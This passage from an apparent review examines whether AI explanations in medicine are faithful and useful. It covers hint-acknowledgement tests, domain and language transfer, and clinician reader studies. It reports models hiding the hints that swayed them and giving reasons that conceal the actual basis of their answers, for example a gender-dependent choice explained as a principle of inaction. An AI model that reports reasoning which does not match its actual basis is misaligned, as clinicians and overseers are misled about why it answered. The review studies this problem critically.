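| MedGemma | 87% | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82% | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 28% | 51% | 27% |

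For MiniMax, GLM and OpenBioLLM, harmlessly rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a supposedly important concept. OpenBioLLM's score of 0.28 puts it joint second for faithfulness, but its answers changed about as often when the researchers repeated the same question as when they removed a concept, so the score is weak evidence that it used the concepts it cited. The results for DeepSeek, MedGemma and GPT-4o-mini are more encouraging, because removing a concept changed their answers clearly more often than rewording did.

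These comparisons are rough because a rewording alters the whole question, while a removal may delete only a phrase, and because GPT-4o-mini may have lost some details when it rewrote the cases. But subtracting the rewording rate from the removal rate changes the ranking a great deal. DeepSeek stays first, MedGemma rises from fifth to second, and OpenBioLLM drops to last.

The study's other results also fit the simpler account. Models scored higher on questions that most of the six got wrong, and lower on questions where they gave the same answer every time. Bolla and colleagues take the second result as a warning that a consistent answer may rest on a stable shortcut, but it could also rest on several sound clues. To tell the two accounts apart, the researchers would need separate rewording rates for right and wrong answers, and they report only the combined rate.

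Redwood Research had a similar problem and could measure its size. The thirty models it tested acknowledged hints towards the right answer less often than hints towards a wrong one, with a median gap of 34 points. A hint towards the right answer counts only if the model first got the question wrong, and models sometimes correct such mistakes when asked again without any hint. The researchers therefore asked again several times without a hint and dropped every question that a model ever got right, about 41%. The median gap fell to 19 points but did not disappear for any model. The correctness paradox may likewise be partly real, but Bolla and colleagues' figures probably overstate it.

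### Three commercial models

The models that patients and clinicians are most likely to use are closed, meaning outsiders can query but not download them. On the removal test by Afolabi and colleagues, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly identical results, about 10% each. A hospital that saw only this result might have considered the models interchangeable.

A second test used the same exam questions but added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. All three models chose that option between 74% and 85% of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The researchers used a pattern search to find acknowledgements, which may have missed subtle ones, but that could hardly account for so large a difference.

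Claude was also the least accurate of the three models on the original questions, and ChatGPT was the most accurate. Five physicians who rated the models' replies to real patient questions gave ChatGPT the best marks for accuracy and completeness and rated its potential for harm the lowest. A buyer who relied on exam scores and physicians' opinions would therefore have preferred ChatGPT, which almost never disclosed the hint.

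Unstable answers probably affected the removal test here too. Deleting a reasoning step turned wrong answers right at a higher rate than it turned right answers wrong. Afolabi and colleagues treat this as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning, though not as proof. The same result would be expected if the models' answers were unstable on the questions they got wrong. There were also few wrong answers, and ChatGPT's rate of wrong answers turning right is based on only eight.

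### Which facts about a model help to predict the result

A regulator could excuse many models from testing if some easily available fact about a model predicted how good its explanations were. Family is an obvious candidate, since models from one developer often share methods and data. However, the figures in *Lie to Me* give little support for its description of faithfulness as "family-specific". The paper tested two models each from the DeepSeek, Qwen and OLMo families, and the members of each pair differed by 15, 12 and 24 points, or 17 on average. Two models picked at random from the twelve it tested would differ by about the same amount. Three pairs are too few to show that family never matters, but they give a company no reason to reuse the score of another model in the same family.

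Newer versions did better in the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs, at least in their reasoning text. In Redwood Research's test, OpenAI's newer models did worse. GPT-5 acknowledged hints fairly often, while the newest GPT-5.6 models rarely did, even though they followed wrong hints more than most models. OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning, which may omit some acknowledgements.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared how much each concept in a medical question affected a model's answer with how much the model's explanations implied that it did. Here too, an older model, GPT-3.5, scored higher (0.50) than the more capable GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the test used only 30 questions, so GPT-3.5's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.77.

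Across the twelve models, the number of parameters (adjustable weights) a model uses at each step accounted for only about 7% of the variation in acknowledgement rates. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

Young concludes that training method predicts faithfulness better than model size does. This may be true, but the evidence mostly shows that size is a poor predictor. Six of the twelve models are labelled as trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs. Those six include both the highest and the lowest scorer, so a buyer could not have predicted a model's faithfulness from the label alone. The choice of rewards and data may be what matters, and developers often keep that secret.

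The broader difference between reasoning models and other models seems more informative. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, acknowledged cues significantly more often than other models did. The paper suggests, only as a hypothesis, that rewards based on fixed rules may encourage this. The finding could help a company choose which models to test first, but it can't replace testing each one, because the twelve models in *Lie to Me* were all reasoning models and still differed by up to 50 points.

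The evidence on whether more accurate models score better is mixed. Among the twelve models, the more accurate ones generally acknowledged more hints, and the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.76. There were large exceptions, such as OLMo-3.1-32B, which came eighth on accuracy and third on acknowledgement. Among the three commercial models, the least accurate was the only one that often acknowledged hints. In the six-model study, the more accurate models tend to have lower raw scores but higher scores after subtracting the rewording rate. Less accurate models change their answers more under any edit, which makes their raw removal scores too high, but the subtraction may lower those scores too much.

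A hospital can't assume that two models will behave alike because both have had medical fine-tuning, which is extra training on medical material. The six-model study included two medical models, and MedGemma had the most stable answers of the six while OpenBioLLM had the least stable. They also differ in size, at 27 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues compared four medical models much closer in size, at 7 or 8 billion parameters, and still found a sharp divide. Med42 and Meditron wrote out their reasoning in steps, while BioMistral and OpenBioLLM compressed it. BioMistral nevertheless scored 0.84 for faithfulness on a set of maths problems, a result that Xu and colleagues dismiss as a product of the compressed reasoning. A hospital should read a few of a model's outputs to check whether it writes out its steps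 before giving any weight to its faithfulness score.

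## Whether results carry over from one task or domain to another

A hospital might buy an AI assistant for its emergency department and, a year later, want to use the same model in its memory clinic. The vendor has already tested the assistant's explanations on emergency records, and the hospital wants to know how much of that result applies to patients with suspected dementia.

### Separating the effects of model and domain

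A test score reflects several things at once, and a tester can write it as a sum:

score = average + model effect + domain effect + interaction + noise

The average covers all the models and domains under comparison. The model effect is how far one model scores above or below that average across all domains, and the domain effect is how far scores in one domain are above or below it across all models. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular model does in a particular domain than the average and those two effects would predict. Noise is whatever would change if the tester repeated the test with new questions.

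Whether old results can replace a new test depends on the size of the interaction between model and domain. Suppose the average score is 50. Model A scores 5 points above average and model B 5 below, while scores on exam questions are 10 points above average and scores on emergency records 10 below. The table gives the four scores for three sizes of interaction, ignoring noise.

| Tested combination | No interaction | Interaction of 1 point | Interaction of 10 points |
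|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, exam questions | 65 | 66 | 75 |
| Model A, emergency records | 45 | 44 | 35 |
| Model B, exam questions | 55 | 54 | 45 |
| Model B, emergency records | 35 | 36 | 45 |

Suppose the company has tested everything except model B on emergency records. It would expect B to lose as many points as A did from exams to emergency records. With a 1-point interaction, A lost 22 points, so the company predicts 54 − 22 = 32 for B. The true score is 36, which is close enough for most purposes. With a 10-point interaction, A lost 40 points, so the company predicts 45 − 40 = 5, but the true score is 45. A hospital that relied on the exam scores would also buy the wrong model, because A is far ahead on exams but B is ahead on emergency records.

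The averages don't show this, because they are the same in every column: 55 for model A, 45 for model B, and 60 and 40 for the two domains. A published ranking of models by overall score is therefore compatible with any of the three columns. Testing each combination once isn't enough either, because a surprising score could be interaction or noise, and the tester has to repeat the test to find out which.

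### Eighteen models on seven datasets

The broadest comparison across domains is the simulatability study that Mayne and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They scored explanations by the share of a predictor's errors that they removed. The study tested 18 models on seven datasets, with 1,000 pairs of questions from each. Three datasets were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. Three more covered employees leaving their jobs, people's incomes and the results of a bank's marketing campaign. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another.

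When the researchers combined the datasets, explanations helped the predictors for every model, with gains from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The gain varied more between datasets, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. The models with the lowest gains were three very small ones, with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer. The other fifteen had gains between 24% and 37%, so among models that a company might plausibly sell, the dataset made about three times as much difference as the model.

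Some of the difference between datasets may come from how the researchers built the test. The datasets vary in difficulty and number of features, and the pairs of moral dilemmas differed in how many of each character were at risk, while the other pairs differed in one or two facts about a person. Mayne and colleagues warn against drawing practical conclusions from the comparison for this kind of reason. But they also tested two of the models on questions about social stereotypes, and the gains were again low, at 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% overall for both models. Explanations may be less faithful on socially sensitive questions, in which case a poor result on one such dataset is a reason to suspect a poor result on another.

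The scores also show a clear interaction between model and domain. Gemma 3 12B had an overall gain of 33.7%, among the better results, but its gain on the moral dilemmas was −30.4%, meaning that predictors did much worse with its explanations than without them. The 18 models averaged about 29%. Gemma 3 12B was about 5 points above that average, and the moral dilemmas were 23 points below it, so without any interaction the model should have scored about 29 + 5 − 23 = 11% on them. This calculation is rough because the gains are ratios, which don't average exactly. Still, noise is unlikely to explain a shortfall of about 41 points, since the 95% confidence interval for the score runs from −44.9% to −17.4%.

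All four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models had significantly negative gains on the moral dilemmas. One of them, Gemma 3 4B, had the best overall score of the 18 models. A buyer who chose it for that score and used it on ethical questions would have got misleading explanations.

Results on the medical datasets were steadier. Mayne and colleagues single out only one medical case as doubtful, Qwen 3 1.7B on breast cancer, where the gain could have been zero. So for these three conditions, a company could have predicted that a reasonably capable model's explanations would help, though not by how much.

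Even when explanations improve predictions on average, individual ones can mislead. Mayne and colleagues counted the cases in which all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. The rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. In one moral dilemma, four men would die if a car continued and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained, without mentioning gender, that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

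These rates probably overstate the harm done by explanations, because they include cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway. They are still high enough to matter in a hospital, and the errors would be hard to predict. For breast cancer, a misleading explanation was 1.83 times as likely when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Tumour grade affected the models' answers more than any other feature, but it carried no extra risk of a misleading explanation. A tester who checked only the most influential features would have missed the problem with radiation therapy.

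A score for one kind of text also does not apply to another. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation written for the user improved predictions more than the chain of thought did, perhaps because the explanation was about a fifth as long and named the important features directly. In the cue test in *Lie to Me*, the chain of thought did better.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

The strongest evidence that something carries over is the explanation swap, in which predictors read another model's explanation for the same answer. The swap reduced the predictive gain about as little for the other model families as it did for Qwen. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3 models. Across all five families, the swapped explanations kept 88% to 95% of the predictive value.

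This may help explain why the dataset mattered so much. Standard medical reasoning may predict most models' answers about diabetes better than any standard reasoning predicts their answers to moral dilemmas.

The swap offers a hospital limited reassurance because the model-specific part of the gain is small, and it varied by domain, from 0.9 points on the moral dilemmas to 4.6 on breast cancer. The swap also used only cases where the two models agreed, which makes them look more alike than they are.

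When models diverge, the part of an explanation that is specific to one model can determine whether people predict that model's answers correctly. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low salary, junior position, age and education. The models then disagreed about a similar employee who had more education and longer tenure. All five predictors got the new answer right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

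### The same questions in eight languages

A hospital may also want to use one assistant in several languages. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked four open-weight models the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. The questions covered eight subjects, two of them medical. In one test, the researchers replaced a single word of the model's chain of thought with its opposite and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. If confidence doesn't change, the written reasoning probably had little influence on the answer.

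On factual subjects, including medical ones, the altered word affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Resck and colleagues suggest that a model often recalls a fact directly in English, which it was trained on extensively, but has to work out the answer in a language it handles less well. A model has to work out mathematics and logic problems in any language, and on these the average effect of the altered word hardly changed between languages.

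An English test would therefore understate how much the models depend on their reasoning in Yoruba, though this is at least an error in the safer direction. The Yoruba reasoning may not disclose more, because a model can depend on its reasoning and still leave out a hint that swayed it. The models were also small (4 to 8 billion parameters), and only 35% of their Yoruba outputs contained both usable reasoning and a valid answer, compared with 97% in English. A hospital would have good reason to reject them before testing their explanations.

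To measure how far models agreed overall, Resck and colleagues correlated the scores of each pair of models across all the combinations of language and subject. The correlations averaged about 0.3, ranging from 0.10 for Aya and Qwen to 0.52 for Llama and Qwen.

These correlations give a rough idea of the size of the interaction. Treat each combination of language and subject as a domain, and assume that interaction and noise are unrelated between models and similar in size for both. Then:

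correlation = variance of domain effects ÷ (variance of domain effects + interaction + noise)

A correlation of 0.52 means that about half of the variation in a model's scores came from domain effects that the other model shared. A correlation of 0.10 means that only a tenth did, and the rest was interaction or noise. Much of the rest could be noise, because some models gave few valid answers in Yoruba and Swahili. Two other ways of scoring the same data gave higher correlations, between 0.28 and 0.66. Even at 0.66, a test of one model couldn't reveal a third of the variation in another model's scores.

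### Moving a model to unfamiliar text

Explanations can score better on text unlike a model's training data, though a company might expect them to get worse, as accuracy usually does. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, also expected them to get worse. They trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether reviews were favourable, and applied it to other sets of reviews without retraining. They then used two removal tests to score the words that five attribution methods had picked out, and in many cases the scores were higher on the new reviews.

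The researchers call this rise misleading because randomly chosen words often scored higher on the new text too. The table shows sufficiency, one of the removal tests, for a model trained on Yelp business reviews. The highlighted words come from a method called scaled attention. The researchers rescaled the test so that higher scores are better.

| Text being explained | Highlighted words | Random words | Difference |
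|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (as in training) | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Full film reviews | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The explanations got their highest raw score, 0.45, on single sentences, but that was also where they beat random words by the least. A company that reported only the raw score would be claiming an improvement when its explanations had lost half their advantage over random words. Some methods lost all of it. DeepLift, for example, was used to explain a model trained on reviews of musical instruments. It scored higher than random words on comprehensiveness for other instrument reviews (0.29 against 0.26), but lower for grocery reviews (0.25 against 0.27).

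The differences from random also suggest that it matters how similar the domains are. Three of the six models learned from Amazon reviews of music, groceries or instruments. When they moved between those categories, the advantage of scaled attention on the sufficiency test changed by at most 0.04. The other three moved between Yelp and two kinds of film review, and the advantage changed by up to 0.12. With so few datasets this is only a hint, but it fits the common-sense view that a result is safer to reuse in a similar domain than in a very different one.

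Scaled attention was the best of the five methods on every dataset, old or new, so the choice of method carried over even though its scores did not. That may not hold for language models that explain themselves. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) compared three kinds of self-explanation on the task of judging the tone of film reviews. Counterfactuals were the most faithful for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and redacted text for Falcon 40B. The best kind also changed with the task. For the largest Llama 2 model, counterfactuals worked only on film reviews, and word lists only on two of the other three tasks.

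*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) used the same design and the same six pairs of datasets, and reported that scores were generally higher on the familiar text, except for models trained on Yelp. A regulator therefore couldn't safely assume that scores on new text will be too high, or correct for a change of domain by taking a fixed amount off the old score.

### When some of a patient's tests are missing

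The domain can change even while the clinic, the disease and the model stay the same. Researchers often develop medical models on complete patient records, but records in clinical practice have gaps. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, measured how such gaps affect explanations. The study used data from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and a model that predicted which of them would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Every patient had an MRI scan, a PET scan for amyloid (a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease), a spinal fluid analysis and a genetic test. Kamalov hid the data from these four tests in every possible combination, filled or flagged the gaps in five ways, and compared the results with those from the full records.

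Accuracy fell only slightly, from about 0.91 with full records to between 0.88 and 0.90 with gaps, where guessing would score 0.5. But the feature attributions assigned between 12% and 23% of the credit to tests whose results the model had not been given. When all four tests were missing, the share was between 28% and 45%.

Kamalov calls these attributions unfaithful, but they may describe the model accurately, because many models replace a missing value with a stand-in, such as the average result for other patients, and the stand-in can affect the output. These attributions are still dangerous, because a physician who reads that the PET scan contributed to a poor prognosis will assume that the patient had a PET scan. A faithfulness score from complete records can't show how often this would happen.

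In the second half of the study, three open-weight Qwen 2.5 models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 turned the attributions into short reports for physicians. When the prompt did not point out the missing tests, the Qwen models acknowledged them 48% of the time and Claude did so 90% of the time. When the prompt listed the missing tests, both rates were 88%.

A physician may care more about whether the missing test is worth ordering. Kamalov checked the reports' statements about this by restoring the hidden result and seeing whether the prediction moved by at least 10 percentage points. With the basic prompt, the Qwen models were right 39% of the time and Claude 17%. With a template that had a field for each missing test, the figures were 41% and 82%. The change in report layout reversed the models' ranking, even though the patients and disease were the same. The figures for the basic prompt are based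 on only a few hundred statements, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

The Qwen models and Claude also erred in opposite directions. Over all the prompts, 71% of the Qwen models' statements were that a missing test would change the prediction, but the test changed it in 26% of cases. 76% of Claude's statements were that the test would make no difference, and it gave this answer in about a quarter of the cases where the genetic test result did matter. A clinic that switched from Qwen to Claude would go from ordering too many scans to missing some useful ones, and an overall error rate wouldn't show the change.

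One result did carry over well, from artificial gaps in patient records to real ones. Kamalov also tested the models on 60 patients whose records had real gaps. With the basic prompt, the Qwen models acknowledged the missing tests 44% of the time, compared with 50% when the same gaps were created artificially. A company could therefore learn a good deal by testing a model with data deliberately removed, at least when the patients come from the same research programme.

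### Heatmaps for different findings

In medical imaging, heatmap quality can vary within a single type of scan. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared heatmaps with a human benchmark for locating disease. Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, fell furthest behind the benchmark on findings that were small or had complex shapes, and it did better when the model was more confident. A company that tested its heatmaps mainly on enlarged hearts would learn little about how they perform on small nodules. These comparisons measure plausibility, or agreement with human judgment, so they don't show whether the heatmaps were faithful to the model.

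Saliency maps have failed on medical images of more than one part of the body. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) examined the maps for collapsed lungs and pneumonia, and advised developers who want to locate an abnormality to use a model trained for that purpose. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) applied four criteria to X-rays of the upper limb and also found the maps untrustworthy.

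Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, found a similar weakness in a commercial prototype. They altered chest X-rays so that the prototype's accuracy fell by 8.6% while its heatmaps stayed the same. Experts who tried to pick out the altered images were right less than 45% of the time, so a radiologist would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

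A regulator can reasonably treat good and bad results differently. If a heatmap method has failed on images of chests and arms, that is reason enough to demand evidence before anyone uses it on knees. A method that passed on chests and arms could still fail on knees, and patients would be harmed if the failure were discovered only after deployment.

### How much is known about medicine

None of these studies directly estimates the interaction between model and medical domain, though Resck and colleagues estimate one between language and type of question. The evidence supports a range of sizes for the interaction. It seems small when little changes. For example, Qwen 3 32B had gains of 27%, 30% and 26% on three datasets when Mayne and colleagues reworded its role in the prompt, such as from medical assistant to physician to cardiologist. The interaction was very large for Gemma 3 12B on moral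 dilemmas. For a move from an emergency department to a memory clinic, its size lies somewhere between these two cases, but nobody has measured it.

The medical evidence is also more limited than the number of models suggests. The three medical datasets in the simulatability study are small tables with between 8 and 13 facts about each patient. On questions with two possible answers, Qwen 3 32B was right about heart disease 52% of the time and about breast cancer recurrence 32% of the time. A hospital would not deploy a model with accuracy this low, and explanations might behave differently in a model that was good at the task. The language study used medical exam questions, the dementia study used one disease and one research programme, and the heatmap studies used X-rays of the chest and upper limb. None of these studies covers free-text emergency records, pathology slides or the choice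 of treatment.

In a summary of their study, Mayne and colleagues propose applying their test to many medical datasets to learn about each domain's particular risks. An experiment with five models, six medical uses and two separate samples of patients for each combination would take only 60 tests. The repeated samples would allow researchers to distinguish interactions between model and medical use from noise.

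## Whether explanations help the people who use them

A hospital could have a faithfulness score for every model and clinic and still not know whether seeing the explanations improved its doctors' decisions. Suppose the emergency assistant suggests a clot mainly because the patient took a long flight, and its explanation accurately gives that reason. A physician who thinks about the reason should see that it is weak and look for better evidence. But a busy physician may not read the explanation, and another may assume that the assistant also weighed the pulse and oxygen level. A physician who had correctly suspected pneumonia may switch to the wrong diagnosis because the assistant gave a reason for it.

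Clinicians do ignore and misread explanations in practice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In one study, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they received an accurate model's predictions, with heatmaps, during routine work on COVID-19 chest X-rays. In another, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations.

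### How a reader study works

Testers measure usefulness with a reader study, in which clinicians diagnose a set of cases. A full version compares their diagnoses under three conditions: no AI, the AI output alone, and the AI output with an explanation.

If a study doesn't test the prediction without the explanation, any benefit from the prediction gets attributed to the explanation. In a study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. A company that compared only the neurosurgeons' unaided accuracy with their accuracy using both could advertise a gain of 6 points from explainable AI. The prediction accounts for 5.2 of those points, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant.

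The tester can have every clinician work under every condition or randomly assign each clinician to one. Using the same clinicians throughout requires fewer people and removes differences in skill between conditions. But if they always see the explanation last, some of the improvement may come from a second look at the case. Random assignment avoids this problem, although small groups can still differ in skill by chance.

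Time matters as well as accuracy. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants needed 140% more time to process a richer kind of visual explanation, while ordinary heatmaps did not slow them down.

The cases must also include some that the AI gets wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice. An explanation that only made people agree with the AI more often would also have improved their accuracy.

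Suppose a reader study of the emergency assistant gives these invented results:

| | Physicians correct with the answer alone | Physicians correct with the answer and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 85% | 90% |
| Assistant wrong | 50% | 30% |

Seeing the assistant's reasons makes physicians more likely to follow it, whether or not it is right. If the assistant is right in 90% of cases, the reasons raise physicians' overall accuracy from 81.5% to 84%. If it is right in only 70%, they lower accuracy from 74.5% to 72%. Physicians behave the same way in both calculations, so explanations that help with one model can do harm with a less accurate one. Even when overall accuracy rises to 84%, physicians do worse on the cases the assistant gets wrong.

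Another control is to give people deliberately meaningless explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases without AI, then with a suggested dose, then with the dose and a faulty explanation. The researchers made the explanations faulty by shuffling which contributions went with which patient features, and did not tell the clinicians. If clinicians do equally well with real and shuffled explanations, the content of the real ones isn't helping them. Random words serve the same purpose in a removal test.

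### Heatmaps from a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment of this kind. It recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI. In six others, a model gave its predictions, and a random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The experiment used an ordinary model for three of these six cases and deliberately used a systematically biased one for the other three.

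One biased model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows the model's heatmap for a patient who did not have pneumonia. The heatmap highlights signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. A clinician who read it correctly would have had good reason to reject the prediction, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

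Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The estimated benefit of adding heatmaps to the biased model was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

The study therefore shows that heatmaps didn't come close to undoing the damage, but it can't show that they were useless, because at the top of the interval they would have recovered more than half of the loss. A smaller concern is the fixed order of the cases. The Hospitalist reports that the two cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison with the baseline. Either would have affected the clinicians with and without heatmaps equally.

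### Written reasoning

A reader has to work out what a highlighted bone on a heatmap means, whereas a language model can generate an explanation in words. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations improve diagnostic accuracy in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The first group had no AI. The second saw only GPT-4's answer, the third saw its answer with step-by-step reasoning, and the fourth saw its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each.

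Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer. The second figure is the better measure of the explanation's effect, and its confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

Even the 7.2 points reflect a change in GPT-4's answers as well as the effect of the explanation. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it gave only an answer. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. The reasoning group was still ahead after they adjusted statistically for whether the answers and explanations were correct. But when they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally correct in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. They point out that this comparison drops the cases where AI help mattered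 most.

The data from Spitzer and colleagues offer little support for their explanation of the benefit, which is that radiologists caught GPT-4's errors by following its reasoning. Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time when they saw only the answer. When the diagnosis was right, they adopted it 91% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94% if it contained errors. The cases differ between these groups, so the comparison is rough, but the radiologists seem to have judged the diagnosis more than the reasoning behind it.

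The list of five diagnoses did worst of the three formats, although it is closest to how doctors normally work. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list adopted that choice between 63% and 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

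### Citations

Many medical AI assistants cite sources for their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied one called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and lists the passages it used. 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and passages, rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could change their own answer.

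Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA's help led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones. Chanda and colleagues then separated two kinds of good judgement, which are adopting CORA's answer when it is right and the physician is wrong, and resisting it in the opposite case:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer | Resisted CORA's wrong answer |
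|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Citations that seemed supportive were associated with better decisions by physicians when CORA was right and much worse decisions when it was wrong. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and physicians did not reliably distinguish such passages from passages that did show this.

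The figures on resistance come from only 48 decisions, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing the answer. Those who had already begun to doubt their own answer may have rated the citations more generously, so their ratings may have been partly a result of being persuaded. Testing this would require varying the citations at random, and this study had no group without them. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reported more trust in a language model's answers when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones.

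The result also depends on the model. CORA was right on about 87% of the questions with Llama 4 Scout, the model used in the physician study, and on 93% with GPT-5. A hospital that switched to GPT-5 would have about half as many wrong answers to catch. But the hospital would not know whether its physicians would resist the remaining wrong answers more or less often, because a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

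### Where explanations have helped

Among AI systems that diagnose from images, explanations have shown the clearest benefit in skin cancer. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, was 2.8 points higher with an AI that gave detailed, dermatology-specific explanations than with the same kind of AI without explanations. In an earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, such explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses.

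The table compares the experiments that had a condition with AI output alone. The figures for Jabbour and colleagues' ordinary model and for the list of diagnoses are each the difference between two published results.

| Readers | Explanation | Change in accuracy compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, ordinary model | Heatmap | +1.5 points |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | Heatmap | +2.3 points |
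| Neurosurgeons | Heatmap | +0.8 points |
| Dermatologists | Detailed dermatological explanation | +2.8 points |
| Radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning | +7.2 points |
| Radiologists | List of five diagnoses | −2.5 points |

Only the gains for dermatologists and for step-by-step reasoning are clearly larger than chance would produce. The typical effect of an explanation is small compared with the 11-point loss from a biased model, so a company should not count on explanations to make up for that loss.

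Explanations that make the reader compare alternatives may help more. Ud Din and colleagues found only two studies in which explanations clearly made clinicians safer, and both used such a design. One showed readers similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. The results are promising, but the studies involved only 16 and 10 clinicians.

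### How rarely anyone checks

*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, by Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), covers 371 studies that applied explanation methods to cancer scans. Only 193 validated the explanations. Of these, 104 (54%) relied on feedback from experts or users, 10 (5%) relied on quantitative measures, and 74 combined methods. Expert feedback may be only a radiologist's opinion that a heatmap looks right, which tests plausibility.

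Hauser, Kurz and colleagues (2022) found in *Explainable artificial intelligence in skin cancer recognition* that only 3 of 37 studies had evaluated people's performance and confidence when they used a system with explanations. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026) repeat that count in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* and ask for tests of what clinicians do when they disagree with the AI. But the literature search behind the count is more than four years old, and the melanoma studies have since filled part of the gap.

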